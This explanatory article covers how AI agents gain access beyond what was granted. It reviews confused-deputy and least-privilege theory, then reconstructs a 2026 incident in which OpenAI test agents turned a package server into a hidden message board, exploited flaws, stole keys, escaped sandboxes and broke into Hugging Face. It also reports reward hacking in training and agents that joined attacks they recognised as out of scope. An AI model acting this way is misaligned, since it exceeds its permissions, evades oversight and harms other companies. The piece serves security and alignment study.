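# How AI agents gain more access than they were given: chained credentials, vendor integrations and tools

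## What an agent is allowed to do and what it can reach

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running code or using other systems. Unlike a chatbot that only returns text, an agent can send an email, edit a file or start a program. The people who deploy it decide what it can access, such as a mailbox, a code repository, a database or sometimes a whole machine. The agent often has more access than they write down, because other systems accept its credentials, such as passwords or keys, as proof of identity or permission. Those systems have access of their own, and an agent working through them can read or change things that nobody meant it to reach.

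Computer scientists described this gap decades before language models existed, and most of the terms for it come from them. Governments have recently begun to address it. The guide *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate released with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists privilege risks first among its security risks. One of the five, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026), named privilege escalation (gaining rights beyond those granted) among the new risks that agents bring.

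### What an agent holds

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, sends the model its standing instructions, the user's request and a description of each available tool. The model replies with text. If the reply has the form of a tool call, the runtime executes the call and appends the result to the list of messages, which the model reads before its next step. The model can reach files and networks only through the access that the runtime holds.

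That usually includes some mixture of the following.

- **Tools** are programs with defined inputs, for instance to search the web, write a file or send a message. A tool that runs shell commands is a special case, because it opens up every program on the machine that the agent's account may start.
- **Tokens** are credentials in the form of a string that software presents with each request. A token's scope is the set of actions and resources for which it is valid. Many agents find and use their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. According to Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, the protocol relies mainly on OAuth, a general standard for issuing tokens.
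- A **service account** is an account that software uses in place of a person. An agent that runs under one has all of the account's rights, including any that an administrator added long ago for some other program.
- **Network position** means the set of machines to which the agent's own machine can open a connection. A computer inside a company's network can often reach databases and internal pages that an outside computer cannot, and some of these ask for no password, because whoever set them up took being inside as proof enough.

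The usual precaution against all this is a sandbox, an environment meant to limit which files, processes, networks and identities a program can use. On Linux, the operating system gives the program its own restricted view of which folders exist, which other programs are running, which connections are open to it and which user it runs as. For agents, Pirch and colleagues would also keep credentials out of the sandbox unless someone explicitly grants them. They warn that a sandbox protects completely only if every relevant effect passes through it, so a single unfiltered channel or helper program outside the sandbox leaves the protection incomplete. A sandbox also governs only one machine. If it lets requests through to an outside service, and the agent holds a valid token for that service, what the agent can do there depends on the service's own rules.

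Those rules may have little information to work with. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines whether a particular action is allowed. With an agent, the person who asked for the task, the model that chose the action, the runtime that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be separate. The service can verify that a token is valid without knowing whether the person who asked for the task wanted this action or had any right to it.

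### Permission and authority

An agent's nominal permissions are the access that someone has granted it on paper or in configuration. Its real reach is everything it can read, change or cause, directly or through other systems. The distinction goes back at least to Miller (2006), whose dissertation, *Robust Composition*, distinguishes a program's permissions from its authority. Permissions determine what the program may do to the objects it can access directly. Authority covers the effects it can cause, whether through its own permissions or through permitted interactions with other programs.

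In the dissertation's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to a system's password file. A program called Bob does not, but it may send messages to Alice. If Alice writes whatever text Bob sends into the file, Bob has authority to change the file without having permission to. This breaks no rule. Bob's authority depends on how the permissions are arranged and also on how Alice behaves, which no list of permissions records. Real reach is slightly broader than Miller's authority. The dissertation counts only effects that the system's rules allow, but a real agent may also reach something through a fault in how those rules are enforced.

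The same thing happens with email. Most online shops let a customer who has forgotten a password choose a new one by following a link in an email, so anyone who can read the customer's mailbox can get into the shop account. Suppose the customer gives an assistant the mailbox password to sort the mail. The assistant can now get into the shop account too, with its saved card and address, although the shop never gave the assistant access. This is transitive trust: A can affect C because B accepts A and C accepts B. Here A is the assistant, B is the mail provider and C is the shop. The same applies to an agent with a token for reading mail. Its permission nominally covers one mailbox, but it can also reach the accounts whose reset links arrive there.

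In their 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder asked how one would find out whether a user named O'Hara could in any way access a given file. Besides checking who has access now, one must check whether O'Hara can change who has access, whether he can change who may make that change, and so on. The tutorial nevertheless deals mostly with direct access. They called this perhaps its chief defect, since conceptually "there seems to be no reason to distinguish direct and indirect access". According to Miller, checking current permissions is trivial but unsafe because it misses indirect access, while working out exactly what authority someone could eventually gain is intractable, so a safe answer has to be an overestimate.

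### Three routes to more access

MITRE's *Privilege Escalation*, an entry in a catalogue of attackers' methods, describes an adversary who tries to gain higher-level permissions, commonly through system weaknesses, misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. For agents the definition needs to be broader, because there may be no adversary. An agent that meets an obstacle may use a stronger credential because it gets the task done. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) warned in August that agents may find shortcuts or loopholes that technically achieve an objective. An agent can gain the same access as an intruder this way without any malice.

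The most familiar way for an agent to gain extra access is through a software flaw. A program does something its makers did not intend, such as running data as code, and the agent ends up with rights that the configuration did not grant. The configuration may have been sound, but the software failed to enforce it, so the remedy is to patch the software.

A misconfiguration is a mistake in how someone set up software that is working as designed. For example, an administrator might leave a storage folder open to everyone, or a firewall rule might let test machines connect to production ones. Someone has to notice the setting and change it, because a software patch won't fix it.

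The remaining route is a valid credential that is broader than anyone intended. For example, someone issues a token so that an agent can read one project, but the token works for every project in the organisation. The service accepts the agent's requests because the token covers them, and its logs record the activity as authorised. This overlaps with misconfiguration, since somebody also chose the token's scope, but the two require different checks. A review of the service's settings can find nothing wrong when the problem is an overly broad credential stored on another machine.

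*Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives an example of this kind of excess that involves no attack. A game of Solitaire needs to draw in its window, receive clicks and keystrokes, and perhaps save a game. On the widely used operating systems of 2003, it ran with all of its user's authority. It could have searched the user's email and sold what it found, "all the while playing only within the rules of your system". Miller and Shapiro concluded that the fault lay in these systems' model of access, and that each system was working as its makers had specified.

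### Least privilege

The standard answer is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that this limits the damage from an accident or error, makes unintended uses of privilege less likely because privileged programs interact less, and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Access held or used beyond what the task needs, like much of Solitaire's, is called over-privilege.

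The same list also includes a less famous principle, least common mechanism, which says that designers should minimise the mechanisms that many users share and depend on. Every shared mechanism, they wrote, is a potential path for information between its users. This applies directly to agents, because a sandbox may carefully separate two of them and still connect both to one shared service.

Miller found it unclear whether the principle of least privilege calls for least permission or least authority, and thought the difference enormous. If the mail-sorting agent's token can only read one mailbox, a reviewer who compares its permissions with the task would approve it. But a reviewer assessing its authority would also check which other accounts send their reset links to that address, because the agent might be able to use those links to get into them.

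### The compiler and the billing file

The best-known argument that careful trimming of permissions cannot solve the problem comes from a story in Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy called the story nearly true and said it took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a system directory. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The company also wanted the compiler to collect statistics on which language features people used and write them to a file in the system directory, so staff gave it the right to write to files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler passed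 the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's rights and allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects each. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. A ban on writing to the system directory would block people with legitimate business there, and the directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code. A check for the billing file would not protect the other sensitive files in the same directory. The code that wrote the output was correct until someone widened the compiler's rights. Anyone trying to foresee the problem would have had to examine every case where the compiler wrote a file.

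He concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who started it and its own right to the directory, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. That makes it a confused deputy, a program that a less privileged party leads into misusing its own authority. The underlying condition is ambient authority, which is permission that applies to whatever a program asks for because of who the program runs as. The file's name carried no permission, and the operating system automatically supplied the compiler's.

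Tymshare tried letting a program state which of its two authorities it meant to use, but some applications soon needed more than two, and there were forms of authority other than access to files. Reducing a program's authority also doesn't help much while programs refer to files by name. Miller and Shapiro give the example of the Unix copy command, which receives two file names as text. Since the user might type any name, the command has to be able to open any file the user could open. The least authority it can work with is therefore all the authority the user has over the file system.

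Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. To name the billing file as the output, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for that file, which this user did not have.

### What changes when the program is an agent

The confused deputy problem applies to agents almost unchanged. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it as an agent accessing a resource at a user's request when the agent is permitted to access that resource but the user is not. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent does so because it has access for administrative work. Surapani and colleagues accept that none of the security principles involved is new. But an agent is a new kind of program to place between a user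 and a resource, and it differs from a compiler in ways that make each part of the old problem harder to contain.

An agent chooses its own steps. Pirch and colleagues point out that even a "skill", a written description of how an agent should do a job, does not fix what the agent will do, because the same skill can lead to different tool calls depending on the model, the task and whatever else is in the context. This undercuts the more hopeful part of Miller's analysis. If Alice is an ordinary program, an analyst can read her code, establish that she never writes Bob's text into the password file, and exclude that path when estimating Bob's authority. The analyst has no comparable code to read if Alice is a language model. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as completely untrusted because, they argue, making models resistant to manipulation seems infeasible for the foreseeable future.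 This assumption overstates what a well-behaved agent normally does, but it is the safer basis for deciding what the agent should be able to reach.

An agent can also respond to a refusal by reading the error message and trying other routes, whereas a conventional script usually stops. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes agents as adapting their behaviour to results and in some cases creating subtasks or further agents. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that unwanted access paths go unnoticed because normal use does not exercise them, and they listed ignorance among the things outside the computer that can supply some protection. A forgotten key in an old folder may have been safe for years because nobody had a reason to look there, but it is much less safe with an agent that searches folders whenever it gets stuck.

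An agent can take direction from text it reads, such as a web page, a document or an incoming email, whereas the Tymshare user had to put the billing file's name in the one slot the compiler provided. Prompt injection is text in such material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. It lets a stranger with no account in the organisation use the agent's rights. Surapani and colleagues note that a mailbox is therefore both something the agent needs permission to read and a possible source of instructions from outsiders. In all four agent systems that Pirch and colleagues examined, trusted and untrusted data went into the same context.

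The instruction may also come from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that lacks a permission and asks one that has it to act for it. The second agent then treats the request as authorized. The same pattern can defeat processes that involve no AI. According to the paper, language models are especially prone to it because developers do not generally train them to question the authority of whoever is instructing them.

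Pirch and colleagues judge that established techniques from operating systems could mitigate many of the weaknesses they found, though some of what agents do remains insecure by design. Least privilege is harder to apply because it requires knowing in advance what access the job needs. Booth and colleagues ask industry how an organisation should establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed", but they don't offer an answer. An agent with too little access fails at legitimate work or looks for another way to do it, while granting enough access for every contingency gives the agent far more than its task needs on most days.

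## OpenAI's evaluation agents and the shared package server, May to July 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing in closed environments gained access to the internet, another company's systems and administrator accounts on part of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The incident became known for the break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, but the agents' access had been growing for two months before that, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. They gained most of this access through one server, which they had permission to use for installing software.

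Much of this account relies on OpenAI's own statements. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' conduct for the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood Research. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the first steps in May and the last ones on 19 July.

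### One server and one credential

OpenAI ran each task in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs on a machine that may host many others. The agent typically had a command line and could install software packages, while separate network rules determined what the container could connect to. Many tasks were supposed to run without internet access, so OpenAI hosted its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog, to supply their packages. The containers requested packages from this server, which fetched them from public registries over its own internet connection.

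When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it described the test environment as highly isolated, with network access limited to installing packages. This accurately described the agents' nominal permissions, but their actual access also depended on whether they could get the package server to fetch something other than a package. This was a case of transitive trust, because the server accepted requests from the agents and could reach the internet.

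By design, many workloads also used the same credential for the package server. A server cannot tell agents apart by identity when they share a credential, and the agents may be able to read anything one of them is allowed to write. Wijk and colleagues add that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity, so an agent could notice packages that agents in other containers were installing. The server was the kind of shared mechanism that Saltzer and Schroeder warned about.

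### May: a missing file

The earliest file that OpenAI knows an agent wrote to the server dates from 20 April. The chain OpenAI reconstructs begins on 8 May, in a training run. An agent had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, but it could not open them because its container had no internet access. OpenAI had not intended the task to be impossible. The agent kept trying for a long time and attempted server-side request forgery, an attack that makes a server send a request on the attacker's behalf. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file to the package server.

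On 12 May another agent lacked a protein database file that it needed for its task. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day on, other agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the server as a message board. They needed no software flaw to do this, because their valid credential let them write to the server as well as read from it. They could therefore communicate between tasks that OpenAI intended to keep apart.

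By 26 May, agents had got request forgery to work, partly by using information from the board. This time they exploited a flaw in the server's software. The server became a confused deputy, much like Hardy's compiler, because an agent that wasn't allowed to use the internet directed a program that was. The flaw would have been much less useful to the agents if the server had been able to contact only a short list of package registries.

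On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload used another route to get beyond the limited web access OpenAI had given them through a separate, controlled service. They found six valid Hugging Face tokens that their owners had accidentally exposed in public, and used them to create a repository and set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's hosting. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode contributed to the July break-in.

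An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around this time, but the information did not reach the people who later handled the incident.

### June: administrator rights

On 11 June OpenAI began training a new experimental model, which it wanted to be highly persistent. The model had access to the same server and could benefit from messages that agents of earlier models had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which reconstructs the sequence of events from a talk OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference. Later that month OpenAI tested the model on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a program and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof.

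During one of these tests, on 26 June, agents became administrators of the package server. Their shared credential entitled them to ordinary tokens, and a previously unknown flaw in how the server checked tokens before renewing them let them get one with administrator rights. They needed no further flaw after that. They created their own administrator accounts, which would keep working after the first token expired, and installed plugins, a regular feature of the product, to run their own programs on the server.

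On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert that something in the research environment was scanning the network for open connections. The responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run, and it continued.

This changed only after the agents' traffic overloaded the server late on 4 July, causing an outage. The next day, responders found the unauthorised account, the plugins and the altered settings. OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Over 5 and 6 July it removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable functions, restricted the requests agents could make and reported the flaw to JFrog. It brought up a fresh copy of the server, which also erased the messages.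 Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

These repairs were a sensible way to deal with a compromised server. But the new copy still had a path to the internet, and containers running untrusted agents could still send it requests. According to OpenAI, the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance, even though the people who responded on 27 June had identified it.

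### July: the same server again

On 8 July, less than two days after the rebuild, the agents got back on the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw in the package server. They also rebuilt the message board. They no longer had the shared credential, but the server let anyone on the internal network create folders without logging in, so the agents wrote their messages as folder names. The missing login requirement was closer to a configuration problem than to a flaw. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main board by 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files.

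On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access, meaning unrestricted control, on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. OpenAI does not explain how. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but the outbound network controls blocked the connection. The agent had escaped its sandbox but remained confined until it exploited the package server, because the controls that blocked direct connections did not prevent it from getting out through the server.

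From there the agents moved on to Hugging Face, where between 10 and 13 July they combined leaked user credentials with further flaws to gain control of production systems. Other agents kept working on OpenAI's own server. One workload used another unknown flaw to replace a trusted container image, the template from which a new container starts, with its own file. OpenAI found no sign that anything ran the replacement. On 13 July agents used a flaw in how the server unpacked software packages to run code on it and copy the server's signing key. The server accepts any token signed with this key, so anyone who has the key can issue administrator tokens.

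### 19 July: what the earlier agents left behind

The final escalation involved a different internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's then unreleased Astra but with different later training. In a test on 19 July, its agents found the stolen key material in a part of the package server whose settings let anyone on the network read it without logging in. Earlier agents had left the material there, along with what was needed to decrypt and use it. The new agents issued themselves an administrator token, which the server accepted. They didn't need a new flaw because the key was still exposed and valid six days after the theft.

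In a separate run that day, agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to escape one of the server's containers and take over the machine running it. OpenAI does not make clear how much the two runs drew on each other. In the run with the reused key, the agents then became administrators of a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines managed as one system. OpenAI's Black Hat speakers, whom Willison quotes, attributed part of this to a configuration error: service accounts had more permissions than they needed. Agents also took an automated build system's tokens from a compromised machine and used cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

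That tool had already raised an alert at 12:03 UTC over unusual activity by the server's accounts. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, three minutes after an agent solved a benchmark challenge in the intended way.

During the clean-up, in the first hours of 20 July, responders disabled 311 repositories on the package server that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Those accounts would have kept working even if responders had replaced the stolen key, because an administrator account doesn't depend on the token that created it. Responders also shut down six groups of containers that agents had started on the cluster. OpenAI later removed the package server from this research environment. By then, it had asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials and learned that its agents were behind the Hugging Face break-in, because Hugging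 Face had already revoked some of them.

### OpenAI's explanation in training

OpenAI looks to reinforcement learning to explain why agents attacked a package server when their task was to fill in a spreadsheet or pass a benchmark. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success, which makes whatever led to the reward more likely. If a task is broken and the agent succeeds in a way nobody intended, training reinforces that behavior.

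OpenAI searched its old training records for examples. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library and could test the original only from outside. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original, copied the answer and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post. The interface had no function for this, which led the agent to discover that its browser had been given excessive access and ran with root privileges. It used these to take control of the machine and change the time directly, and was also rewarded.

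This kind of probing became more frequent during one training run that contributed to the persistent model. OpenAI also trains models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes the message boards arose when models carried that habit into settings without the tool.

No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the ExploitGym benchmark's 898 tasks (22%), and these 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If OpenAI counted each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one of the others. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part in the discussions. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the benchmark's creators that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve through the weakness the agent is supposed to use. This estimate can be higher than 22% because a model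 can sometimes find the right string by another route.

The association with unsolved tasks is strong, but running time may explain part of it. An agent that solves its task stops, while one that cannot keeps running and has longer to find the board. OpenAI would accept this, since it regards persistence as part of the cause. The link to training is less certain. OpenAI found the trend using AI monitors that it had tuned to detect such behaviour after the incident, and it reports no experiment with a comparable model trained without the faulty rewards. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training. The training explanation is plausible and fits what the agents did in May, but so far only OpenAI has had the evidence to check it.

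### The hundredfold reduction

OpenAI argues that its customers were never exposed to agents like these. For the tests, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking and given the agents short, generic instructions. After the incident, it built an evaluation to measure how often a model working on ExploitGym attacks infrastructure outside its task. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and standing instructions used in OpenAI's products.

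If the result holds, whether a model carries out these attacks can depend heavily on what it has been told about staying within bounds, so a test with minimal instructions is a poor guide to how often a commercial product would misbehave.

Little more can be concluded from the experiments, which OpenAI calls preliminary. It says the rate "can drop" by this much, which may describe the best case. It attributes the result to the ChatGPT setup in one passage and to the setup of Codex, its coding agent, in another. It does not give the underlying rates, the number of runs or the name of the model, and it does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the software. OpenAI had blocked access to the persistent model after the incident and told Wijk and colleagues that its own researchers could not use it either, so the test may well have used a different model.

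Making each agent less likely to attack also does not reduce the overall risk by the same proportion. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once. If 600 agents in such a run would otherwise have attacked, a hundredfold reduction would leave about six, and a single agent that finds a way out can post it for the rest. The instructions would also not have changed what the agents could access, because the server would have accepted the same requests.

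Similarly, OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI had improved the system with this incident in mind. And on 27 June, people did receive an alert, understood much of what it meant and let the run continue.

### Whether security or alignment failed

Several security specialists saw the incident mainly as a failure to control access. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, said the whole escalation went through one piece of shared infrastructure that had broader access than it needed. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, said the incident would look like any breach of the past decade if the attacker's identity were left out, though it was writing mostly about the Hugging Face side. In Scientific American's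 *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, Stephen Casper of Harvard said the environment appeared to be neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI was wrongly blaming the technology.

That last complaint fits OpenAI's first statement better than its later ones. In July the company described an isolated environment and models going to extreme lengths. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which appeared with the technical report, OpenAI still calls the models' behaviour misaligned, but concedes that it had not applied its product safeguards to internal tests and had handled early warnings badly.

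The steps give the access-control view considerable support. The May notes required only a shared credential, and the July board required none. On 19 July, anyone could read a valid key, and some service accounts had excessive permissions. A competent review could have found each of these problems. But "ordinary" does not describe the whole episode, because the agents also found at least four previously unknown flaws in the package server. A permissions review would not have listed those flaws, though reviewers could have asked why a server that untrusted programs use should be able to contact the whole internet.

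Wijk and colleagues report that the instructions told agents to use only the intended weakness, and that agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined it anyway. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt, so outsiders cannot judge its wording. But some agents that found the board declined to take part, and one noted in its reasoning that the activity was clearly unethical. These agents had much the same access as those that joined in, so access alone cannot explain the difference.

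Some of the disagreement is about whether "rogue" is the right word. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor at Surrey, told Scientific American that the system had not "gone rogue", since it did what it was asked to do. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge made a similar point to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, saying that the models never deviated from the goal they had been set. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, agrees that they showed no malicious goals of their own. He would still call the behaviour rogue, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task. Most definitions of alignment require a model to respect the limits of a task as well as its goal, so they would count this behaviour as misaligned.

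Which failure mattered more is still disputed, but the access-control view seems stronger. A human intruder with a foothold in one of those containers would have had the same paths available, however well the models behaved. Better-aligned agents would have made it much less likely that anyone used those paths, but nobody can yet guarantee that every one of tens of thousands of agents will behave well. The events after 6 July are an argument against relying on security alone. OpenAI had closed the hole it knew about and withdrawn the credential, but agents that kept searching found another hole in less than two days.

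### Containment since July

OpenAI's new rules bar high-risk or untrusted workloads from having "direct or transitive Internet access", which explicitly covers the indirect path. Technical controls are supposed to enforce this. Such workloads must run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions, and OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the services they can still reach. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company has removed potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are rights an account keeps even when it is not using them. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. When monitoring indicates a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the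 alarm is false. This rule would probably have stopped the run of 27 June.

The ban on transitive access has an exception for a service that connects agents to internet content. High-risk workloads may use it to get stored copies where a specific workflow needs them, and other research workloads may fetch live pages through it case by case. The exception is much narrower than the access the old package server gave, but agents are again sharing a service that sits between them and the outside world, so what they can reach depends partly on what the service can reach.

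Kahn (2026) reported in late September, in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, that agents had got out of a sandbox again after the first round of changes and that OpenAI had stopped training once more. By October, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, the company had moved to offline environments for training and testing its frontier models and had set its strongest models to attack those environments. In these trials the models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated between tasks that OpenAI had tried to isolate.

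## Hugging Face: from one data worker to several clusters, July 2026

The OpenAI agents that had reached the internet through the package server guessed that Hugging Face might hold answers to their benchmark tasks. By 13 July they had administrator rights on at least one of its clusters, copies of four private code repositories and a key that let them issue their own identity tokens. They needed software flaws to get into Hugging Face's production systems, but then advanced mainly by using valid credentials.

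Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July, before it knew whose agents had attacked it. It followed with a detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. OpenAI's August report covers the same days from the attacking side. Outside specialists have since examined the timeline step by step, most thoroughly in Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026). Delinea sells credential management tools, so it has a commercial reason to present the incident as a credential problem, but OpenAI's report confirms most of the steps Delinea lists.

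Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, spread over four and a half days. The agents spent roughly two and a half of those days inside the company's infrastructure. Daily counts in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, show 7,677 of the actions (44%) on Saturday 11 July. Most of the 17,600 failed. Delinea assigns only 271 to the three phases in which the agents moved between internal systems. Trying thousands of unpromising routes takes a human attacker weeks, but the agents could do it in days.

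### A launchpad on Modal

The agents' route through the package server was roundabout, and they soon set up a base outside OpenAI, on Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing. One of Modal's customers had put an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, on the public internet. It compiled and ran any code sent to it, without requiring a login. On 9 July the agents began running commands there as root. They then used the customer's container to store files, relay requests and launch the attack on Hugging Face.

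Modal states in *a note on the hugging face agent incident* that its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way". The agents' code ran inside the customer's own container, no other customer's work was affected, and Modal does not open its sandboxes to unauthenticated traffic by default. Hugging Face later amended its timeline to clarify that the agents had not hacked Modal, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*.

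Modal's defence is sound. OpenAI came to the same conclusion, and neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face describes the agents breaking out of that container. Modal's isolation protected its other customers, but the agents did not need to break out to reach Hugging Face, because the container could already send requests to the rest of the internet.

It is less clear whether this step needed a flaw. Modal says the application worked as the customer had designed it. But Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, also said the customer's code had a vulnerability. OpenAI says its model exploited the application to get a root shell. The missing login alone would have let the agents run code there.

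### The chain of access

Hugging Face runs much of its software on Kubernetes, which places programs in pods (groups of one or more containers) and distributes the pods over machines called nodes. Each cluster has a control plane, which assigns pods to nodes, issues tokens to programs and stores secrets such as passwords and keys. The table shows each step in the agents' access, from the Modal container to the source code. Some of the later steps overlapped in time.

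| Credential or trust used | Who accepted it | What it opened |
|---|---|---|
| No login required: an application open to anyone | The Modal customer's application | A container with root access and an internet connection |
| Valid credential: 14 user tokens exposed in public | Hugging Face's public platform | The right to publish datasets from those users' accounts |
| Flaw: the worker trusted the configuration of an uploaded dataset | The worker that processes datasets | First the worker's own files, then the ability to run code on 41 workers |
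| Valid credential: a fixed password in the worker's environment | An internal database for the dataset service | Read access to that database |
| Valid credential: the identity of the machine under the worker | The cluster's control plane | New 24-hour tokens for the storage driver's service accounts |
| Valid credential: the storage driver's right to create pods | The same control plane | Root access on one node, then a presence on eleven |
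| Valid credential: the access gained so far | The cluster's store of secrets | Many secrets, including one object that held 136 keys |
| Valid credential: a connector credential shared between clusters | Every cluster configured to trust the connector | Administrator rights beyond the first cluster |
| Valid credential: a signing key for identity tokens | Services that trusted the key | Private files, through tokens the agents wrote themselves |
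| Valid credential: a key for enrolling devices | The company's private network | A route to internal build machines and source code |
| Valid credential: a key for the source code service | The source code host and build system | Four private repositories, a proposed change and one build run |

Delinea concludes that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control to escalate. That is a fair description of what happened inside the cluster, but it can understate the importance of the software flaws. The agents used such flaws to cross OpenAI's outer boundary and enter Hugging Face's production systems, and they could not have reached the later credentials otherwise. trackr.live's *Valid Credentials and Overbroad Grants* (2026), a security blog's analysis, adds that escalation without an exploit is still privilege escalation, because a role with too many rights is an authorization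 defect.

### From an uploaded dataset to a node

An agent found the 14 user tokens in a public dataset on 10 July and posted them on the agents' message board. The tokens gave the agents no special access, since anyone can open a Hugging Face account and upload data. But the company automatically processes uploaded datasets on workers inside its production cluster, and these workers had much more access than the uploader.

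Early on 11 July the agents published a dataset whose configuration pointed to files on the worker. The worker opened them and returned their contents. The worker was a confused deputy in almost exactly Hardy's sense, because it used its own permissions to read files that the uploader had named. Hugging Face's filter rejected the agents' attempts to make the worker fetch forbidden network addresses, but it did not cover local files.

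The agents had not run any of their own code at this point, but they received the worker's environment (the settings a program gets when it starts), which included cloud keys and a database password. Delinea considers this flaw more instructive than the next one, because any flaw that lets an outsider read a program's files exposes every credential stored in them. A company can estimate that exposure in advance by counting those credentials.

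The second flaw was a template injection, in which the worker ran part of the dataset's configuration as code. OpenAI dates the first confirmed command on a worker to 16:07 UTC that day. Agents eventually ran code on 41 workers.

From a worker, an agent could request temporary credentials from the cloud provider's metadata service for the machine running the worker. The control plane then treated the agent as that node. This identity alone gave little access. One agent running GPT-5.6 used it to read information about the node and its pod, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets.

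Another agent got further by using the node's identity to request new tokens for the storage driver, the software that connects pods to disks. The control plane issued them, as it was set up to do. The driver had permission to create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no policy blocked pods with full access to their host machine. At 19:53 the agent created such a pod and became root on the node. Six minutes later it logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment.

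The node's own permissions were therefore fairly narrow, and a review of those permissions alone would have found little wrong. But the node could also do everything the storage driver could do, because the control plane let the node obtain the driver's tokens. This is the gap between permission and authority that Miller described.

### One secret, 136 keys and a shared connector

According to Delinea's reading of the timeline, the agent read the cluster's stored secrets between 20:23 and 21:32. One object contained 136 keys. Two were particularly useful: an enrolment key for the private network, and the credential of an internal connector, a service for reaching and managing Hugging Face's clusters.

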